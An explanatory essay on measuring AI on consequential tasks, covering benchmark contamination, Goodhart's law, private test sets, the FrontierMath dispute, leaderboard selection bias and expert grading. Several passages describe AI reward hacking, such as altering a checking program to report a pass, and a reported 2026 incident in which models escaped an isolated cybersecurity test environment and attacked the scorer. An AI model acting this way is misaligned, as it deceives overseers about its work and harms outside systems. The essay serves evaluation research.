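# Measuring AI on consequential tasks without handing developers a training target

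## Consequential tasks and how a test becomes a training target

Developers, researchers and governments use benchmarks to measure what AI systems can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The shortest tasks include coding puzzles, such as writing a function that merges two sorted lists. The model answers in seconds, and a program runs the function on a dozen prepared inputs to decide whether it passes. At the other end of the range is the sort of job a small clinic might give a freelance programmer, who has to replace the old appointment system, transfer ten years of records, and have the receptionists using the new system by Friday. This takes a skilled person about a week, and the clinic's manager then decides whether the result is worth paying for.

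The clinic's job is a consequential task, meaning an entire piece of work whose completion matters economically, scientifically or for safety. The puzzle belongs to a component-skill benchmark, which tests one skill used in such work and is usually short and automatically scored. People who want to know whether AI will replace programmers, speed up research or make large-scale crime easier need to know how it performs on consequential tasks. But puzzles are much easier to build and score, and most benchmarks have looked more like puzzles.

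A measure becomes a training target when developers try to raise it. They can do so through training data, choice of model version, or reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and the training favours whatever scored well. A higher score may then mean that the model is more able or only that it is better prepared for the test, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

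### What a score is worth

Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is how closely a measurement reflects what it is meant to measure. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, explained it with the survey question "How satisfied are you with your life?" An unhappy person may claim to be satisfied in order to look good, which makes the answer a poor measure of well-being. Similarly, a model can merge lists perfectly and still leave the clinic without its records.

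AI benchmarks often use tasks that are only weakly linked to the ability they stand for. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, warns that this leads to poorly supported claims and misdirected research. Scoring is part of the cause. Testers who need verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose success a program can check quickly and cheaply, will tend to leave out work that can't be checked this way. The writer Ramez Naam calls this a selection bias towards cut-and-dried tasks in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concedes much of this about its own tests. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as "cleaner" than real paid work. It also reports that AI agents did worse on messier tasks and that their performance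 dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by algorithm.

Informational value is a separate property. It is how much a result should change an informed person's estimate of real-world capability. Suppose the disputed claim is that AI agents will soon do most professional work. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the claim after seeing a result are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the result's probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. When both sides expected the same score, that ratio is close to one and neither has reason to change its estimate. Something like this happened in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of late 2022, where forecasters and subject experts debated near-term catastrophes. Open Philanthropy noted that sceptical and worried experts made the same forecasts for MATH and MMLU, two well-known benchmarks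 of self-contained questions. The experts disagreed about what would follow from those scores, and the benchmarks could not resolve that disagreement.

### The 2023 call for benchmarks

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy offered to fund benchmarks of AI agents and, in a companion call, other evidence, such as randomised trials and surveys of use (Cotra, 2023, *Two New Requests for Proposals*). In the first call, an agent is a language model joined to a program that carries out the actions the model selects, for instance in a web browser or command line, and feeds the results back to it. Most benchmarks at the time tested question-answering. The few that tested agents mostly used games or small web tasks, and Open Philanthropy thought that even a perfect score on the latter would leave it unclear how close agents were to handling larger tasks.

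The call set an ambitious standard for benchmarks, which was that a high score should make a sceptic much more open to the idea that AI could soon automate large parts of important professions, and a low score should reassure someone who expects catastrophe, at least for a while. Three properties, the "three Cs", were supposed to help a benchmark meet this standard.

- **Construct validity.** Tasks should come up in a real profession (or in the course of causing real harm), with as little artificial simplification as possible. Benchmarks set in games faced a higher bar, since no obvious mapping leads from skill at chess to impact on the world.
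- **Consequential tasks.** The hardest tasks should take an expert in a fairly common and well-paid profession a few hours or more. The call's extreme example was a proposal by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman: tell a system to make a million dollars.
- **Continuous scale.** Scores should climb gradually as models improve. Several benchmarks had jumped from under 10% to over 50% in a short time, which is useless as advance warning. The suggested remedies included partial credit and a ladder of tasks, from changing one feature in a small codebase up to refactoring a large one.

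The call allowed benchmarks to lack four other properties in order to have these. A benchmark could be expensive to run, with a single task lasting hours and costing hundreds or thousands of dollars. Scoring did not have to be cheap and objective, so human judges were acceptable. Results did not have to be exactly reproducible, because work that involves other people never is. A benchmark could also have only ten or twenty tasks, whereas WebArena, a benchmark of web errands, had 812.

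Open Philanthropy gave up these properties because it expected them to conflict with the three Cs. They are also most of what a developer wants from a training exercise. Reinforcement learning requires a great many tasks that a computer can run repeatedly and score without a person, so a test that is slow and expensive, has few items and depends on human judgement is awkward to train on directly. The call did not make this argument. The slides for its webinar, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, do mention keeping some benchmarks unreleased, but to avoid speeding up AI development, a concern on which Cotra had surveyed about 30 safety researchers. The $25 million in grants that followed went to several kinds of benchmarks.

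The best-known attempt at a continuous scale since then is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. To calculate it METR first needs human baselines, which are timed or scored attempts at the same tasks by qualified people. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

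log-odds of success = *a* − *b* · log *t*

and the 50% horizon is the *t* at which the log-odds are zero, so that log *t* = *a*/*b*.

People often misread a two-hour horizon. The model is usually several times faster than a person, so the figure does not mean that it works alone for two hours, nor does it mean that the model can do everything a person can do in that time. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The scale may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a straight line in log *t*. He found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally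 hard for the models, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models have a time horizon of about one human work week, which doubles roughly every 3.6 months. By that measure, the clinic's job is within reach. But in the same week, OpenAI reported that its models do less well on the real tasks its employees give them than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite, which is a reason for caution (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

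### Four routes from test to target

Some of that gap may come from differences between the tasks, and some from developers having aimed, deliberately or not, at tasks like those in the test. Developers can do this in at least four ways.

*Leakage.* A tester publishes tasks and solutions so that others can repeat the test, and people copy them into code repositories, blog posts and forum threads. Developers then gather web text in bulk to train the next model and may collect the solutions without meaning to. The model can then answer the test partly from memory. Researchers call this contamination, a term that also covers a model with a browser finding the solution online during the test. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark whose problems come from public repositories, is exposed to both. Unpublished tasks are safer but can also leak, because testing a model over the internet sends the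 tasks to the company that runs it. METR will use an outside host of open models for its private tasks only if the host agrees to retain no data.

A developer can train a model for a benchmark without seeing any of its items, because the published description shows what kind of task it contains. The developer builds or buys a few thousand practice tasks of that kind, each with an automatic scorer, and trains the model on them, which raises its benchmark score. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* describes a version of this. Most of the METR tasks that were between one minute and sixteen hours long came from a set named HCAST, whose documentation describes every task. Very few tasks were between two and four hours long, and most of those were cybersecurity contests, so the post recommended training on such contests to anyone who wanted a longer time horizon.

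That recipe is weak evidence about what developers do, but an experiment has measured the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The researchers trained versions of one model on a fixed budget and varied how much of the training data came from the Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. This gain did not require any test items to leak. With enough practice on jobs like the clinic's, though, a model might actually learn to do such jobs.

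A model can also learn reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the scoring method without doing the intended work, for instance by altering the checking program so that it reports a pass. Reinforcement learning favours whatever scored well, so the model can learn to exploit a flaw in a practice task's scorer and may then look for the same flaw in the real test. METR searches its runs for reward hacking, both by hand and with language models, and has several people review the suspicious ones before it settles a score.

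Towards the end of development, a company usually has several candidate models of about equal quality. It can run all of them on the test and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta had on Chatbot Arena just before it released its Llama 4 models. Every score combines true skill with some luck, and the highest of several scores is likely to have had good luck. If 27 versions have exactly equal skill and the errors are normally distributed, the best score will average about two standard errors above their true skill.

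The same researchers tried this on the live site. They entered one model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were around 20 points each, so chance alone would produce a gap like this, and a company free to withdraw the lower score would have kept the higher one. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the Arena and so has an interest in the rules, but anyone with access could repeat the duplicate test to check the result.

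*Rankings.* Journalists, customers and investors follow published league tables, so managers make a place in the table a goal for the next model. Teams choose data and methods that helped last time, and other companies copy them. Singh and colleagues describe how a prominent benchmark shapes research directions and funding across the field, and how an unrepresentative one can draw researchers towards less useful work. This route needs no access to the tasks, and the wish to rank well also motivates much of the other three.

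### Goodhart's law

This is known as Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern seen in past data is likely to break down when somebody starts using it as a means of control. The popular version is that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people often confuse under that name.

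The regressional form is the mildest and the only unavoidable one. Let the measure *M* equal the true goal *G* plus random noise. Selecting for high *M* then selects for both high *G* and lucky noise. If *G* and the noise are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances *v* and *w*, the expected value of *G* for a given score *m* is *m* · *v*/(*v* + *w*), which is closer to the average than *m* is. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of true skill, a model that scores ten points above average is probably about eight points better than average. Similarly, the winner among 27 near-identical versions probably scored highest partly because of lucky noise.

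In the extremal form, selection leads to extreme values of the measure, where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, puzzle scores may track usefulness well among models that solve between 20% and 80% of the puzzles, but hardly at all among models that solve every one.

In the causal form, someone raises the measure without advancing the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a scoring model learns to reward length, and selecting answers by its scores yields longer answers that are no better. Leaked solutions raise scores in the same way. Practice tasks are more like Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a teacher who drills students in general test-taking. Scores on two tests then correlate less than before, because the drilling has changed one of the factors that connected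 them.

The adversarial form requires a second party with its own aims, such as a developer that submits one version of a model to a leaderboard and sells another. Another example is the possibly legendary story from colonial India in which the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which optimizing a measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. If very large gaps are common enough, selecting hard for high scores mostly finds cases with those gaps. The average agreement between a benchmark and real work, which validation studies usually report, is therefore a poor guide to what will happen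 when developers optimize for the benchmark.

### Four designs

Testers have answered with four broad designs, each aimed mainly at some of the routes.

Private held-out task sets are the most direct way to prevent leakage. The tester keeps the tasks from developers and the public, runs the models itself and publishes only the scores. Developers therefore cannot train on the tasks, and they have less to copy when they build practice tasks. But a developer that learns the score of every version it submits can still pick the one with the highest score, which may be partly due to luck.

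In expert-graded open-ended work, models do the kind of job a professional would get, and professionals judge the result, as the clinic's manager would. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. The design is meant to keep developers from training on practice tasks, because it gives them no cheap automatic score to train against.

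Human uplift trials measure how an AI system changes what people achieve, compared with having no system or a different one, by assigning people to the alternatives at random. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, with either of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with the older one, Opus 4.6. Remembered answers help a model less in these trials because a person has to put them to use. The trials protect more strongly against a company testing many versions of a model and choosing the one that scores best, since testing 27 candidates would require 27 groups of skilled people.

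Telemetry, meaning records of how AI systems are used and how they perform in ordinary use, requires no test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, tracks how much the company's researchers use coding agents, how much code they contribute and how many experiments they run. Telemetry has no fixed items to leak or imitate. The hope is that developers competing for rankings will also have to make their systems more useful to somebody in order to improve their figures. This is most plausible when outsiders choose what to count. Here, however, OpenAI's own measurements showed that the company had met a goal it had announced a year earlier, to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026.

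## Keeping the tasks secret

A model cannot recall an answer that never reached its training data. In 2023, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent ones. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of memorisation. The samples are small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

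With a private held-out set, every task is like one of those recent problems. The strongest form of the argument for such sets comes from a session at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference: if no model can train on the test, contamination is "impossible by design".

Testers who keep their tasks secret do not need to know what was in a model's training data. Otherwise, they have to look for contamination afterwards, which works badly. Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers have built statistical detectors that try to infer from a model's behaviour whether the data contained a given text. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tried several on OLMo 2, an open model known to have been trained on the practice questions of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but not on its test questions. None of the detectors could reliably distinguish the practice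 questions from the test questions.

A private set is also cheap to reuse. Once the tasks and an automatic scorer exist, the tester pays for little besides computing to test another model, whereas a human trial needs new participants every time. *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional workflows from the data company Snorkel AI, lists estimated costs of $318 to $1,340 per run for three leading models. Because all models get the same tasks, the tester can also compare new models with older ones.

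Truong and colleagues add an argument from the economics of contracts. Staff who know exactly how their manager calculates the bonus will concentrate on whatever counts towards it. If she announces two formulas and says she will pick one at random, a cautious employee has to do reasonably well on both. Similarly, a developer who does not know what the test contains has to improve its model more broadly. The result assumes, among other things, that employees dislike risk and know better than the manager which parts of the job come easily to them. Truong and colleagues would keep the questions secret but publish what the test measures and why its scores are good evidence of that, as the College Board does for the SAT, the American university-entrance test.

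### How a private set is run

Most testers publish some of their tasks so developers can see what the test involves and check that their software works with it. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal questions in 17 domains, has a public validation split and a secret test split. It also has 672 items in reserve, which will replace the test split if it leaks.

Having both public and private tasks also gives the tester a check for contamination. If the tester divided the tasks at random, an uncontaminated model should do about equally well on both parts. Suppose it succeeds on a share *p*₁ of *n*₁ public tasks and a share *p*₂ of *n*₂ private ones. The standard error of the gap *p*₁ − *p*₂ is then

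√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

With 500 tasks in each part and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the two parts' success rates is about 3.2 percentage points, so chance alone will seldom produce a gap of more than six points.

*MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well agents use software tools, splits its tasks into public and private sets in this way. The gap between a model's public and private scores ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points, and only one model did better on the private tasks. On average, OpenAI's models did 8.4 points better on the public tasks, Google's 5.2, Anthropic's 4.8 and open-source models 3.8. Because nearly every model did better on the public tasks, those tasks may be slightly easier, so comparing the gaps across models is more informative. The average gap for OpenAI's models is three to five points larger than for the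 other groups. *MCP-Atlas* treats this as a reason to look further and not as evidence of contamination, because it compared few models and the groups were uneven in size.

A tester can reduce this ambiguity by measuring the normal gap between public and secret scores. *NitiBench+* did so with 13 models. Its public and secret splits ranked them almost identically, so a later model that does much better on the public split will look suspicious. *GIM* (2026), a test of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, compared public and private results for 47 model configurations. The correlation was about 0.97, and no model did unusually well on the public part.

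Secrecy also depends on who sees the tasks. The people who write and review them and the tester's staff all know some of them, but running the test exposes them more. Companies run their best models on their own servers, and the tester has to send each task there in full. If the model is an agent doing the clinic's job, the servers also receive the files it opens and the output of every command it runs. They don't receive the answer key. But unlike a student taking the SAT, who can remember only a few questions, the company could log all of this and, as Truong and colleagues point out, use it in later training. A contract can forbid this, but the tester cannot easily tell whether the company has complied. When a developer releases a model's weights, the tester can avoid the problem by running the model on its own machines.

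There may soon be a technical solution for closed models too. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a trial at Google DeepMind in which neither side had to show the other its secrets. The model answered the test questions inside an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing institute AVERI ran unreleased prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small models. An agent that works for hours with a browser and a dozen programs would be much harder to run inside an enclave.

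Tasks don't stay secret forever, so testers also plan to replace them. *LiveClin* (2026), a test of clinical cases, has a private leaderboard with new cases every month, three from each of 72 disease groups. Clinicians check every case. New tasks limit the damage from a leak, but they make scores harder to compare over time. If this month's cases are harder, a better model can score worse than an older one did, and the tester has to run the older models on the new cases to see which is better.

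### GSM1k: a fresh copy of a public test

The best-known gap test predates today's agents. By 2024, leading models were scoring over 95% on GSM8K, and many people suspected that some had learned the answers. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned a private counterpart, GSM1k. Human writers saw three of the original problems at a time and wrote new ones of similar difficulty without using language models. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,205 passed the checks.

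A drop in scores on the copy would mean little if the copy were harder, so the researchers tested for that. They showed people four original problems and one new one, and asked them to pick the odd one out. People chose correctly 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Other volunteers solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones in 15 minutes, so the copy was, if anything, slightly easier.

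The worst models did 8% worse on GSM1k than on the original. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families dropped, while the leading models of the time hardly did. Models that dropped more also tended to assign a higher probability to the exact text of the original questions, which suggests partial memorisation. The models that dropped had still learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, did 6% worse but could solve more than half of the new problems.

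Zhang and colleagues had to send the questions to the companies' servers, so they held back a few unused problems in case of a leak. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open-source models reached 95%, because by then it would be too easy to be useful. Consequential tasks are much harder to copy this way. A school problem takes minutes to write, and a tester can throw away nearly half of the drafts. A matching version of the clinic's job would need another clinic whose records are about as disordered.

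### The dispute over FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a private set of original mathematics problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but Epoch AI could not say so without the company's permission. It received that permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3, a model that set a record on FrontierMath. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know that an AI company was the sponsor. A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, started a public argument about the funding.

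OpenAI's access to the problems caused more trouble than its funding. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the statements and solutions, apart from a holdout set. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch AI acknowledged it should have been more open with contributors and promised to tell future ones about funding and access before they took part.

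In its first reply on LessWrong, Epoch AI mentioned a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. A company could keep such a promise and still use the problems to choose between versions of a model or to design its practice problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, as saying that he believed OpenAI had reported its o3 score accurately, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

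Epoch AI was still writing that holdout set of 50 problems, and OpenAI was to receive the statements but not the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer thought this was not enough, because he wanted to see how the model did on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. His objection was reasonable, since a company that has the statements can pay mathematicians to solve them.

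Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports how much of the benchmark's first version OpenAI had. On Tiers 1–3, the main part, OpenAI had all 290 problem statements and 237 of the solutions. On Tier 4, the hardest part, it had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI held back the other 20 problems and their solutions. If OpenAI had trained on what it had, its models should have done worse on the rest. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those held back. Neither difference was statistically significant. Epoch AI's earlier *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5 Pro had solved eight Tier 4 problems, five of them from the 20 that OpenAI had never received.

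This is mild evidence that OpenAI did not train on the solutions, though a holdout of 53 problems can detect only a large effect. The standard error of the 10-point gap on Tiers 1–3 is about 7.5 points, so the true gap could be from slightly negative to about 25 points.

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the new version has 338 problems, 12 of them public, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset. Errors in secret tasks can go unnoticed for a long time because outsiders can't inspect them, but public tests also contain many errors. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of problems that models often failed on that coding benchmark, and in at least 59% of the audited problems, flawed tests rejected correct solutions.

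### Secret tasks from professional work

*Agents' Last Exam* applies the same idea to consequential tasks. More than 300 industry specialists have supplied and checked over 1,500 tasks in 55 sub-industries, with a target of 5,000, and every task has a verifiable outcome. Anyone can see 147 of the tasks, but the rest, about nine in ten, are not public. The best model on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 38% of its tasks in a run that took nearly 183 hours.

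The tasks are closer to paid work than FrontierMath's, and the hidden ones are part of a much larger pool, so the tester could replace leaked tasks for years. But it would be hard to stop 300 contributors from disclosing tasks, and a developer can learn a good deal about the other 1,350 tasks from the 147 worked examples, which come from dozens of trades.

### What secrecy cannot stop

In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) classify contamination by which precautions fail to prevent it. They find that keeping a test set private blocks only one of five routes, the one where the test items themselves enter the training data.

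A secret test can still be based on public sources. If a tester builds a private genetics test from published case reports, those reports are probably already in the training data. A secret question can also become less useful over time. If it asks a model to predict from old evidence which gene causes a disease, and researchers have since found the gene, the answer may be in a newer model's training data.

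Models can also find answers during the test. An agent repairing software may find the correct repair in the project's version history or on the web. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author did not know about the preprint. FrontierMath allows web searches, so this broke no rule, and a human mathematician would have welcomed the preprint too, but it made the problem an easier test than its author intended.

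Cutting the model off from the internet normally prevents such searches. But in July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into other organisations' systems. OpenAI, which ran the test, first reported that the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that the models had attacked the scorer. Angulo and colleagues stress that this was a single incident, with safety settings deliberately relaxed, and draw no conclusion about how often such incidents happen.

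Training on similar tasks is the hardest route to close. Secrecy makes imitation harder, but the Chatbot Arena experiment showed that a developer can double its win rate by practising on the right kind of question without seeing any test items. A gap test will not detect this, because practice raises public and private scores together. Angulo and colleagues suggest changing details that should not matter, such as names, numbers or an irrelevant clause, and reporting how far the score moves. A large drop suggests that the model had learned the pattern of the tasks and not the skill. Such changes are easy to make to a word problem but harder to make to the clinic's job, where a different file format might change the work itself.

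There is a little evidence on whether keeping a benchmark private makes it last longer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 benchmarks and counted one as saturated when the scores of its top five models were too close to tell apart and near the highest score anyone had reached. Private benchmarks saturated about as much as public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. A benchmark can also saturate because models have really mastered its tasks.

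### How scores leak information

Even a tester who hides every task perfectly has to publish scores, and a developer can learn from those. Suppose a company has 20 versions of a model, all equally good, and each would succeed on 50% of all tasks of the relevant kind. The private set has 100 tasks. The standard error of one version's score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points.

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring version should get about 59%, roughly 9 points too high. The company then announces that score, even though no task has leaked.

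The error grows slowly with the number of versions and shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks:

| Equally good versions tested | 100 tasks | 400 tasks | 1,600 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 points | 2.9 points | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 9.3 points | 4.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 6.3 points | 3.1 points |

These figures assume that the versions' errors are independent. Versions of one model tend to fail the same tasks, which brings their scores closer together. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, the best score among 20 versions on 100 tasks will be about 6.6 points too high instead of 9.3.

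Something similar happened to an entrant in a contest with a public leaderboard and a private final test, where the task was to measure muscles in ultrasound images. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) reports that design choices that had raised the public score by a lot also helped on the private test, but those that had raised it slightly did not, as one would expect if the small gains were mostly luck.

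The obvious remedy is to limit submissions. With three attempts instead of 20, the best score in the example would be about 4 points too high, and with one attempt there would be no bias on average. But a strict limit is hard on a developer whose only run fails because of a software fault, and companies can get around it by submitting under other names. It also doesn't remove the bias from picking the best score across companies. If 20 companies each submit one equally good model, the winner's score will still be about 9 points too high.

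Testers can also give coarser feedback, but rounding alone offers limited protection. If the tester rounds to the nearest ten points, any version that scores 55 or more appears as at least 60%, and at least one of 20 versions is almost certain to do so. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a better rule, under which the tester reports a new score only when it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin. This hides small lucky gains, but it also hides small real ones, and a benchmark meant to give early warning needs to show gradual progress.

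The most elegant remedy is the reusable holdout of Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015). It was designed for scientists who test one hypothesis after another on the same data. Applied to AI models, it would work as follows:

1. The tester scores each new version on both the public and the private tasks.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, to which the tester adds a little random noise, the developer receives only the public score. It could have calculated that itself, so it learns almost nothing about the private tasks.
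3. If they differ by more, the developer receives the private score with noise added, and the tester deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the tester stops answering and needs new private tasks.

The noise keeps any single private task from having much effect on the answers, so a developer cannot gradually fit its model to the private tasks. In one simulation, Dwork and colleagues generated data with random labels, so that no method could do better than 50%. Repeatedly using an ordinary holdout to select variables produced an apparent accuracy of about 63%. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

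But the simulation had 10,000 data points in the holdout, and a set of consequential tasks may have 100. With 100 public and 100 private tasks, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so the threshold must be well above 7 or random variation will keep using up the budget. A threshold that high leaves a good deal of overfitting undetected. The method also works badly if contamination has already raised most models' public scores, because the gap then exceeds the threshold for almost every submission.

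A tester can rerun the winner on tasks from a reserve. In the example, the model that scored 59% through luck would then score 50% on average. But this uses up the reserve, and if each task is a week's work, like the clinic's, one person would need about two years to provide human baselines for another 100 tasks.

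## Using work that only experts can grade

Keeping a test secret prevents developers from training on its tasks. Supporters of expert grading hope that it will also keep developers from training on similar tasks, even when the test is public. They argue that reinforcement learning needs many thousands of scored attempts to improve a model much. A program can score an attempt in seconds for almost nothing, but a professional may need hours to read the brief, open the files and decide whether the work is good.

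In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), graders took 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of work from their own occupation, which costs about $86 at median wages. If a training run needed 100,000 scored attempts, grading at that rate would cost roughly $8.6 million and take about 180,000 hours, or a year's work for 90 people. A large developer could afford that, but the delay would be a bigger problem, because each round of training has to wait for the grades on the previous one. The developer would also need nurses, lawyers and engineers on call throughout.

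If this argument is right, models should be strongest on work that is easy to check, and broadly they are. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that agents do best on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. A blog post, *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, looked for such patterns within METR's own tasks by having GPT-5.4 rate them on various properties and comparing the ratings with how hard the tasks were for AI systems. The results left its author somewhat more doubtful that simple, measurable properties explain where models are strong. But nearly all of those tasks are easy to check, so the results are weak evidence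 about work that only an expert can judge.

### How experts grade

In a blind pairwise comparison, an expert gets the brief and two pieces of work, without being told who or what produced them, and picks the better one or calls a tie. The clinic's manager might try two appointment systems, one from a freelancer and one from a model. Comparing is easier than giving marks out of ten because graders don't have to agree on what a seven means. But the result depends on the quality of the freelancer's work, and if that was careless, the model's system may win and still be of no use to the clinic.

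A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with weights. If criterion *j* has weight *w*ⱼ, and the grader enters *c*ⱼ = 1 when the work meets it and 0 when it does not, the score is

Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ

For the clinic, the rubric might give five points for transferring every record, three for preventing double bookings and two for a guide that the receptionists can follow. Rubrics give partial credit and show where the work fell short. But a system that lost a tenth of the patients' records and did everything else well would score 50%, even though no sensible manager would accept its work.

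A tester can also ask whether a paying client would accept the work. This is closest to how the clinic would decide, but work that narrowly fails gets the same score as no work at all, so a model may improve a good deal before its score rises.

All three methods depend on graders seeing things in roughly the same way. As the newsletter Understanding AI points out, people may disagree about whether a finished task was done well. Testers therefore have several experts grade the same work and count how often they agree. The raw share can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two graders who each accept 3% of projects completely at random will agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²), almost always because both said no. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

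κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree. It is 0 for the two random graders, despite their 94% agreement.

### GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval to measure performance on paid office work. It covers 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, journalists and engineers, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, OpenAI chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. At least three reviewers checked each task, and OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, as a "gold subset".

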